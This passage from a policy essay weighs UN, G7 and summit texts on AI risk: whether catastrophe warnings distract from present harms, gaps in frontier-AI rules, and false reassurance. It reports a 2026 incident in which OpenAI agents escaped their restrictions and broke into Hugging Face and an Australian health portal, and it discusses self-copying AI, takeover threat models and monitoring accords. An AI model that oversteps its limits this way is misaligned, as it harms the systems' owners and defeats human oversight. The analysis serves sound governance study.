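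In the 2024 expert poll, the Body also asked whom respondents particularly feared for over the next 18 months. Of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. A severity ranking would have left out this information, which is useful to a government deciding where to send help.

The approach works badly for harms that would affect everyone, which fit under none of the Body's headings. Asking who is vulnerable can show that an engineered epidemic would be worst for people without hospitals, which helps in planning the response. But preventing the epidemic requires answering other questions, such as what AI models can do and who can get access to them.

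Adding one heading, for humanity as a whole, would fix this and take nothing away from children or marginalised groups. The Body's account of its consultations includes the complaint that governance frameworks put risks to individuals ahead of risks to society as a whole. The new heading would extend that concern from society to humanity.

### Three experiments on public concern

BMJ's blog post *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) states the claim about public concern plainly: misinformation and privacy hazards "look inconsequential" next to doomsday. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments on 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800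 Americans in June.

Three of the four groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms and the third's about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded.

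Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up probability and seriousness, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures. The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk.

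| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P-value | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
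| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The adjusted values matter because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of the effect expected if the headlines distracted from present harms.

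One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third study, which found no such drop, deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, not just one chosen at random for each kind of outcome. But half of the second study's participants were British and none of the third's were, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

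In the third study, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The qualifier "automatically" is warranted because each participant saw five headlines once, whereas people who worry about distraction usually have months of coverage in mind. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, cite Swedish research in which the public came to see issues with more news coverage as more important over time.

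Someone rating risks can also give both kinds nine out of ten, but a minister with one afternoon for AI has to choose between them. None of the experiments tested officials or negotiators, or used the text of a declaration. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open how institutions set agendas, allocate money and direct regulators.

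Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as job losses and damage to mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups, which need effective messages, so they have a reason to be realistic about which ones fail. If they are right, a stronger warning in a communiqué is unlikely to have distracted many people from harms such as job losses.

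Hoes and Gilardi published their study in April 2025, after the Bletchley and Paris summits and the Advisory Body's final report. Drafters in 2023 and 2024 could reasonably have feared that a strong warning would distract the public from present harms. The drafters in New Delhi had less excuse for that fear because the study was already published.

### Agendas, laws and grants

The claim about agenda space and money is harder to test. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper sceptical of a leading argument for existential risk, lists signs of policy interest in the subject. They include the 2023 British summit, SB 1047 (a Californian bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks) and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute.

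These examples show that catastrophic risk gained attention and money, but present harms were crowded out only if they lost some as a result. A donor who gave money to prevent extinction might otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 and signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

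Swoboda and colleagues use both cases to argue that politicians have not neglected present harms. They add that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and that organisations working on it continued to receive funding. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Their evidence shows that work on present harms did not collapse, but it can't rule out that this work would have grown more without competition from catastrophic risk. And because the governor rejected the catastrophic-risk bill, that case is weak evidence of what happens when one passes.

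Media coverage gives some further evidence against crowding out. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a cross-country comparison, finds that news outlets tend to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. From 2022 onwards the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, even though this period includes the pause letter and the statement on extinction. But the sample is small, and politicians wrote only 14 of the articles, so it is better evidence of what academics and companies wanted to discuss than of what governments did.

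*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers what politicians in 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats. Extinction could hardly have competed for attention in a sample limited to work, but present harms did compete with one another. When politicians spoke about regulation, their leading topic was copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media, at 36.1%, ahead of algorithmic management, in which software supervises workers. Discussing artists' rights may well leave less time to discuss warehouse staff, yet nobody proposes keeping copyright out of international texts for that reason.

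International texts on AI are also plentiful. The Advisory Body counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles. Leaders' time is scarcer, and at Bletchley they did spend it mainly on frontier AI. Swoboda and colleagues compare this with climate summits, where governments concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. That is a fair defence of one such summit, provided present harms have a forum of comparable standing.

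But the claim about agenda space is weak when applied to the wording of a declaration. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers objected to a letter that, in their view, left out every ongoing harm. They could not make the same objection to a declaration that dealt with those harms at length and added a sentence on catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a British House of Lords committee that took roughly this approach. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wrote that they must not distract policymakers, but it acknowledged that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that early-warning indicators were lacking.

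### Who profits from alarm?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested at White House meetings that the government license those it trusts to train AI models responsibly. The Conversation reports this alongside a remark by Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, that licences "are a kinda moat". A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that might bankrupt a small one. Licensing prompted by fear of catastrophe could therefore protect the companies that raised the fear from competition, even if their executives were sincere.

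The claim that such fear also drives investment is less well supported. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since investors had seen a product that people wanted to use.

Large developers can also gain from the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserve our full attention, and a company that doesn't want regulators examining its future models has good reason to say so. SB 1047 concerned the largest models, and one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing it was the burden on California's AI companies. Whether a rule meant to prevent catastrophe helps large developers depends on whom it covers and what compliance costs. A non-binding declaration imposes no licensing requirements, and drafters worried about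 incumbents could name the concentration of power as a risk in the same paragraph.

### Shared remedies

Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since responsible regulation has to deal with both. The two sides already want some of the same things. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers agreed with the pause letter about watermarking synthetic media, and wanted developers to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, in TIME magazine, argues that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues from the sceptics' side that work on present concerns would also counter longer-term dangers.

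The remedies overlap to varying degrees. They overlap most in incident reporting, because the same office could receive reports of a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition and of an AI agent escaping its restrictions. The Advisory Body proposed that states voluntarily share information about significant AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies.

Testing for present harms overlaps less with testing for catastrophic risks. Both need legal access to the model, but comparing how a system treats male and female job applicants takes different skills from checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Liability works well for a rejected applicant, who can sue, but it is a weaker protection against mass death, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be few survivors to claim.

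Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and treats present harms as a possible cause of catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" account, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or cripples it for good. In her "accumulative" account, smaller disruptions build up and weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, disinformation might discredit election officials while cyberattacks weaken the banks, and a disputed election could then do far more damage than it would today. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly presents today's harms as something that could magnify other existential risks.

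If Kasirzadeh is right, some work against bias and disinformation also reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the two camps have less to disagree about. But she doesn't specify where the critical threshold lies, and until someone does, a government could describe almost any policy as preventing collapse. Decisive risks, in which catastrophe comes suddenly, would also remain. An engineered epidemic could kill millions in a society with honest elections and sound banks, so a text about accumulating harms would still need to mention sudden ones.

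### One budget, two programmes

Shared remedies don't help much when the budget is fixed. Suppose an agency has 20 staff who test hiring and lending software for discrimination. Its government signs a declaration on catastrophic risk and tells the agency to spend a fifth of its effort on whether frontier models could help build biological weapons. With no new money, four people leave the discrimination work, and almost nothing they did there is useful in their new jobs. In this agency, the warning would crowd out work on present harms, as the critics argue. Swoboda and colleagues concede a similar trade-off, since removing bias and toxic material from training data might do nothing against existential risk.

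The loss depends on how much the warning enlarges the budget. Suppose the budget grows by a fraction g, a share c of the new total goes to catastrophic risk, and a fraction k of that share also helps with present harms. Present harms then receive (1 + g)(1 − c + kc) times what they had before, and they lose out only if

**g < c(1 − k) / (1 − c(1 − k))**

If c is 20% and there is no overlap, the budget has to grow by 25% to avoid cutting spending on present harms, so the agency needs five new staff. If half of the new work also serves present harms, growth of about 11% is enough. If the budget does not grow, any new work that isn't fully shared reduces spending on present harms.

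Price would deal with limited money by planning for both kinds of risk together, which raises k by avoiding duplicated work. His main principle is that a more disastrous failure must be more improbable before anyone can safely ignore it. This supports spending something on preventing catastrophe but doesn't settle how much. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement, reasonably argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that the pandemic, climate change and the threat of nuclear war were already urgent. But a government may need years to recruit people who can test frontier models, so it can't safely wait until the danger of an AI catastrophe is urgent too.

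This is the strongest version of the distraction argument, and it concerns decisions that governments make after a summit. Drafters can respond without leaving out the danger, either by asking for additional money in the same text or by stating that new work on frontier AI should not reduce existing enforcement.

### Did silence help?

Governments were evidently able to write about present harms while others were talking about catastrophe. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI for development and human rights in March 2024, four months after the Bletchley declaration used the word "catastrophic". If warnings of catastrophe take attention from present harms, leaving them out should restore some of it. The Paris statement, which omitted existential risk, did contain a definite commitment on the integrity of information, and the New Delhi declaration a year later had a pillar on social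 empowerment. But the General Assembly resolution came before both.

The American objections to the Paris text are more informative because they reportedly covered existential risk, AI's environmental impacts, and perhaps diversity and inclusion. If so, leaving catastrophic risk out of the text did not win the US government's support for work on present concerns.

Testing whether saying less about catastrophe helped address present harms would require comparing governments that differed in how much they said about it but were otherwise similar. The comparison would look at results, such as discrimination cases brought, inspectors hired or money spent on audits. Counting a declaration's paragraphs on social harms wouldn't measure those results, because a declaration can promise inclusion without funding any inspectors.

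## Did the texts leave frontier risk without rules?

Other critics think governments promised too little about frontier AI itself, and that such mild wording on catastrophe left the most dangerous systems without rules. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is the best-known demand for such rules. More than 200 prominent people, including Yoshua Bengio, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included AI that copies itself without permission and AI in command of nuclear weapons.

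The UN AI Advisory Body had accepted part of this assessment a year earlier. It saw a "global governance deficit" and wrote that compliance "often rests on voluntarism". It also counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

One way to judge the size of the gap is to check which functions nobody performs. Six functions matter most for frontier AI, and the Advisory Body included most of them when it described what an international agency might do.

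| Function | OECD, G7 and UN texts | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed danger thresholds | The Hiroshima Code rules out "substantial" risks but doesn't define them | EU law uses training compute; companies set their own limits |
| Independent testing | The Hiroshima Code asks for internal and external tests | Government institutes test some models |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary sharing | Legal duties in the EU; a planned US–China channel |
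| Verification between states | None | None |
| Emergency response | A possible task for a future agency | The planned US–China channel |
| Enforcement | None | Domestic and EU law only |

So the most dangerous systems are not wholly without rules, but hardly any of the rules come from the international texts.

### Thresholds, tests and inspections

A ban on substantial risks does little without a threshold, because a company can always decide that its own model's risks are not substantial. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) surveys the thresholds that had been set or proposed around the time of the Paris summit, when the Seoul ministers' proposals were due. It lists some from laws and many from researchers' proposals, but none that governments had agreed among themselves.

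Most of these thresholds are set in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and outsiders can track compute because the chips come from a few suppliers. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Researchers who want a treaty suggest thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

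The drafters had some excuse for leaving out a compute threshold, because specialists' proposals differed by a factor of ten thousand. Any threshold also goes out of date as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted one proposed treaty, want states to review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. A declaration that takes months to negotiate is a poor place for such a figure. But governments could have agreed to have a threshold and left the number to officials, as the EU did with its AI Office.

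Testing has advanced further. Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and several other countries have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Their tests have serious limits, as Scholefield and colleagues describe. Small changes in how a tester phrases a question can change the result, and nobody can foresee every dangerous ability a model might have. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

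Even with a clear test result, a minister may not know what to do. A model that can't answer hard questions about biology probably can't help a novice build a weapon, but one that can answer them may still be harmless. The researcher Righetti therefore suggests first identifying what evidence would persuade policymakers to stop development, then designing tests to produce it. His hypothetical example was a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. The 2026 trial with laboratory novices came fairly close to this, but no group of governments had agreed beforehand what result would make them act.

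The verification row of the table has the fewest entries. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, describe what verification would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing AI chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections. It would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Developers would need approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and could not conduct any above 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about four times that upper limit.

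Such an agreement would be far more intrusive than anything discussed in a summit declaration. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The questionnaire behind the Hiroshima Code

The G7's code led to a form of monitoring. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework in which organisations that develop advanced AI answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. The topics include risk assessment, security, transparency and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had submitted answers when the OECD published an analysis of them that September.

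A developer can use the questionnaire to explain how it tests for severe risks. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI already say in the documents released with their models that they test for some dangerous capabilities. For companies like these, the framework mostly collects information that a determined reader could have found elsewhere. It probably reveals more about organisations that had disclosed little.

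The framework sets no level of danger at which a model fails, and nobody audits the answers. A company could describe a thorough process for assessing weapons risks, and a reader could not tell whether it worked.

The G7 has made soft rules effective before. In 1989 it founded the Financial Action Task Force, which issues recommendations against money laundering without a treaty behind them. Countries review one another's performance, and the reputations of those that fall short suffer. The Advisory Body praised this arrangement as a template for AI. The Hiroshima process has recommendations and a questionnaire but no such review. The G7 could add one without changing the code, so the gentle wording did not prevent it from checking the answers.

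### An agency "if or when" risks grow

The Advisory Body had to consider whether a new international agency for AI was needed, because its terms of reference covered the functions, form and timeline of one. Its members ended their report with several pages on the question and wrote that they "do not currently recommend" an agency.

The members' reasons were largely political. They had learned in their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Member states had little desire for an expensive new organisation, and the members wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. A blunter paragraph about extinction might have strengthened the case for an agency, but it would not have made governments willing to pay for one.

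The members also doubted that the most familiar model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would fit AI. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully in return for guarantees that they will not build weapons with it, and 182 states have signed its comprehensive safeguards agreements. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. Their objection is fair for AI in general but weaker for frontier models, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips.

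The members named three possible thresholds for reconsidering: the prospect of uncontrollable AI, signs that AI had qualities suggesting the emergence of "superintelligence", and the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state.

None of these comes with a measurement. Untraceable systems are the easiest to recognise, since investigators either find an owner or don't, though the members did not say how long investigators should look. "Prospect" is useful because it lets governments act before an uncontrollable system exists, but some researchers would say that the prospect was already there in 2024. Superintelligence is the vaguest, and the word has since become less useful for marking a threshold because the US government now applies it to all AI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence",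 according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

The report contains no measurable trigger, and the members' "watching brief" gave nobody the responsibility or authority to declare a threshold met. The members left that decision to states, but did not say how many states, in which forum or on whose advice.

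Treaty drafters often avoid such triggers too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at the opposite decision, when to relax limits on AI, and finds that none of the nuclear, biological and environmental treaties he surveyed specified conditions for ending the treaty entirely. He explains that such conditions are difficult to write because they should track the real level of risk and everyone should be able to see when they have been met, but these aims conflict. A treaty could end when AI is "safe enough", but there is no clear way to tell when that has happened. A fixed date would be clear but might have nothing to do with safety. States could ask a council of experts to decide, but they might then refuse to sign because they would be giving up control.

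Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions. The Advisory Body could have done something similar by asking the General Assembly to reconsider an agency in, say, two years. This would have taken almost no effort and required no agreement on how likely catastrophe was. The Body's members knew about deadlines, since the Seoul ministers had set one four months earlier and the Body itself wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Leaving the review undated was a mistake, even given what they knew in 2024.

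No UN body had the task of deciding whether the 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face meant that threshold had been met. Someone could reasonably argue that the agents' behaviour made the prospect of uncontrollable AI real enough to meet it, or that it did not, because people had stopped the agents and investigators had traced them to OpenAI.

### From September to December 2026

Governments made several new arrangements in the months after that incident. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. The briefing placed no obligations on states, although the Council has the power to impose them.

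That same week, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

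It matters which incidents the channel covers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify under Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's, although it is the kind of early warning the channel should carry.

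Triolo adds that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Other governments would still be outside the arrangement. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not alert Canberra.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

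Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This resembles one of the red lines, and it concerns military AI, which the Paris summit had excluded. But it rests on one official's description, covers only "major" operations and has no reported means of verification.

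On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

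By early December the accord had a timetable. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also reports that the companies "will aim" to have the independent board committees meet by the same date. Outsiders will therefore be able to tell whether the companies hired auditors, but they may learn much less about what the auditors found. The companies are also writing the internal standards themselves.

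These arrangements fill parts of several rows in the table, mostly with promises. Nothing the United States and China announced that autumn came close to the enforceable agreement the red-lines campaigners had wanted by the end of the year.

### Would blunter wording have produced rules?

The critics' argument holds only if stronger wording leads to stronger rules. The Bletchley Declaration looks like a counterexample, because the governments there used the word "catastrophic" but accepted no binding duty. Even Britain, which had wanted the word, passed no law on frontier AI in the next two years. The ministers' statement at Seoul was more exact, but it created no binding duty either.

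Two cases are too few to settle this, however. Suppose that a strongly worded text leads to binding rules with probability r. If the cases are independent, the chance that n such texts all fail to do so is

**(1 − r)ⁿ**

If r is 50%, two strong texts would both fail a quarter of the time, so wording could have a large effect that we haven't seen. Many of the same governments wrote both texts within seven months, so the cases aren't independent and are even less informative. Comparing them with the milder texts doesn't show what difference the wording made, because those created no binding duties either.

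The European Union and the United States had both begun making AI rules before any summit text contained the word "catastrophic". The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023, including extra duties for the most powerful models. The Bletchley summit a month earlier may have helped keep those duties in the law during the final negotiations, but the law was already well advanced. Biden signed his order on reporting two days before the summit opened.

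Wording could also have a real effect and still explain very little of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunter declaration would have doubled the chance of a binding agreement, from 2% to 4%. There would still be no agreement 96 times in 100. In the formula for when to warn, e, the share of the loss that a warning averts, would be small. With enough lives at stake, two percentage points may well be reason enough to include a blunter sentence, but its absence would not explain why the rules are missing.

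### Rivalry, companies and mandates

Competition between the United States and China accounts for much more. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration placed new curbs on China's access to AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. With a lead this small, each country has reason to fear a limit that the other might evade.

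Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, a stronger adjective in a declaration would have changed little. But the two countries agreed on an incident channel while fighting over chips, so rivals can still agree on narrow measures that both expect to benefit from.

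Rivalry explains the G7's caution less well, because its members are allies and their code is voluntary too. Commercial interest is plausibly part of the explanation. Most G7 members have few frontier developers, so the burden of a binding rule would have fallen mainly on American companies. Inspections and delays would cost frontier developers money, and Scher and colleagues expect a halt to hurt financial markets as well.

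The evidence that companies blocked rules is circumstantial, though, because a government can want rapid growth in AI without any company asking for it. In 2026 the Trump administration repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation to promote domestic development, and Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing". The companies signed what the government was willing to accept. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies might cite safety when lobbying for rules that shut out competitors. At the same time, he opened an investigation of several AI developers under existing consumer law.

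Weak mandates are a less satisfying explanation, because they mostly reflect how little governments wanted to be bound. The OECD can't pass laws, the General Assembly's resolutions on AI aren't binding, and the Advisory Body could only advise, but governments decide what these institutions may do. If governments had wanted a body with power over frontier AI, they could have negotiated a treaty to create one, as they did for nuclear energy. They did negotiate a binding AI treaty in the Council of Europe in 2024, on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

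Technical difficulty is usually given too little weight. In 2023, even if a willing government had required developers to prove that a model was safe, no one would have known how to do it. But the government could have required them to report incidents and admit inspectors, which takes no new science. The immaturity of testing therefore excuses the lack of a safety standard much better than it excuses the lack of reporting requirements.

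The critics' best reply is that official warnings may slowly persuade governments that a danger is real. If so, mild warnings might delay rules by years, and comparing individual texts would never reveal the delay. Finke argues that governments accepted IAEA inspections, an unprecedented degree of outside control, because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. John F. Kennedy told the General Assembly in 1961 that war would "put an end to mankind" unless mankind ended war first, and he reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or more.

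This could be true of AI, but Kennedy's generation had seen Hiroshima and nearly fought a nuclear war. Events seem to have moved governments on AI too. Crowell & Moring link Trump's June 2026 order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release, to the models' cybersecurity risks. Baker Botts connect some federal agencies' tougher approach to the break-ins that AI agents carried out. Three years of summit declarations had no comparable effect on the US government, although it still preferred voluntary commitments after the break-ins.

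### What the mild texts built

Defenders of the cautious texts can point out that the Advisory Body recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and both now exist. The Global Digital Compact, one of the mildest texts in the group, committed governments to create the panel. No other UN text on AI has led to anything as substantial, and a report that demanded an agency with inspectors might have led to nothing.

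The panel has also issued the kind of special report on emerging risks that the Advisory Body proposed, publishing a brief on the OpenAI incident in September 2026. This is a better result than one would expect from cautious drafting if the critics were right.

But the defenders also need to show that mild wording made the panel possible, and their evidence is no stronger. The wording came before the panel, which does not prove that the panel depended on it. The countries that met at Bletchley used the word "catastrophic" and still supported shared scientific work, including the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which experts from 33 countries contributed. When the General Assembly voted on the UN panel's members, the United States objected to the UN dealing with AI at all. The Advisory Body could probably have proposed the same panel in a report that discussed extinction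 plainly, since a scientific panel is easiest to justify when the danger is serious and poorly understood.

Laying the foundations was also slow, with almost two years between the Advisory Body's recommendation and the panel's first findings. By then, OpenAI's agents had already begun breaking into other systems. When the panel reported on that incident, no state or company was obliged to respond.

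## Did cautious wording reassure falsely?

Critics suspect that mild official texts encourage governments to think frontier AI is fairly safe, and a government that thinks so has little reason to negotiate rules for it. Someone who reads several pages on jobs, bias and access to AI, but only half a sentence on catastrophe, may assume that the drafters looked into catastrophe and found little to worry about. If the evidence was more worrying than that, the text has falsely reassured the reader, even if every sentence in it is true.

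Whether a mildly worded text misleads readers depends on how they think its drafters arrived at the wording.

### What a reader should infer from a mild text

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk of an AI catastrophe is serious. An international body then issues a mild text. If the risk is small, the body writes mildly 90% of the time. If the risk is serious, it still writes mildly 80% of the time, because some member usually objects to anything stronger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the reader's new estimate:

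**(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9%**

The reader has learned almost nothing, since the body would probably have written mildly either way.

Another reader might also start at 10% but wrongly assume that the body writes frankly, with only a 20% chance of using mild wording if the risk were serious. Replacing 0.8 with 0.2 lowers the estimate from about 9% to about 2.4%. The reader's only error is the assumption about how the body writes. False reassurance is the gap between the two estimates, about 6.6 percentage points. A minister who would pay for tests of frontier models at any probability above 5% would fund them at the first estimate but not at the second.

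| How often the reader thinks the body writes mildly when the risk is serious | Estimate after a mild text | Estimate after a strong text |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 9% | 18% |
| 20% (mistaken) | 2.4% | 47% |

People who take official wording at face value are falsely reassured by cautious texts and, as the last column shows, too frightened by strong ones.

Repetition makes the mistake worse. A reader who kept the mistaken 20% and treated each text as fresh evidence would be down to about 0.12%, or 1 in 800, after three mild texts. But many of the same governments negotiated the summit texts under similar rules, so a third mild declaration adds very little evidence beyond the first.

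The example also suggests that a mild sentence can mislead more in an expert report than in a communiqué. Most people know that diplomats bargain over wording. Readers have more reason to expect experts to write what they believe, and therefore to take an expert body's focus on the near term as a finding about where the danger lies.

A weak warning can leave readers less worried than no warning would. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) studies faint praise, in which a mildly positive remark lowers someone's opinion of a person. It explains the effect as an inference from missing evidence: if James were good at his job, his referee would have said so. Similarly, someone who reads only of "potential" risks may conclude that an informed body would have written more if it had known of anything worse. That inference fails once the reader learns that dozens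 of governments could edit the text, since a stronger warning may have been removed in negotiation.

Readers of cautious texts may not allow enough for what is left unsaid. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested something similar in a laboratory game. One player held private information and could disclose it or stay silent, and the other had to act on what they heard. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which nobody gets on AI catastrophes. However, the silent players knew the answer, whereas governments do not know how dangerous AI will become, so their silence may not conceal bad news.

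### How people read "very likely"

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, assigns probability ranges to certain words. "Very likely" means more than 90%, for example, and "unlikely" means less than 33%. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his co-authors tested whether the public understands these words as the scientists intend. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages.

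*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the sentences as the IPCC prints them, along with its table of definitions. Others saw the numerical range next to the probability word every time.

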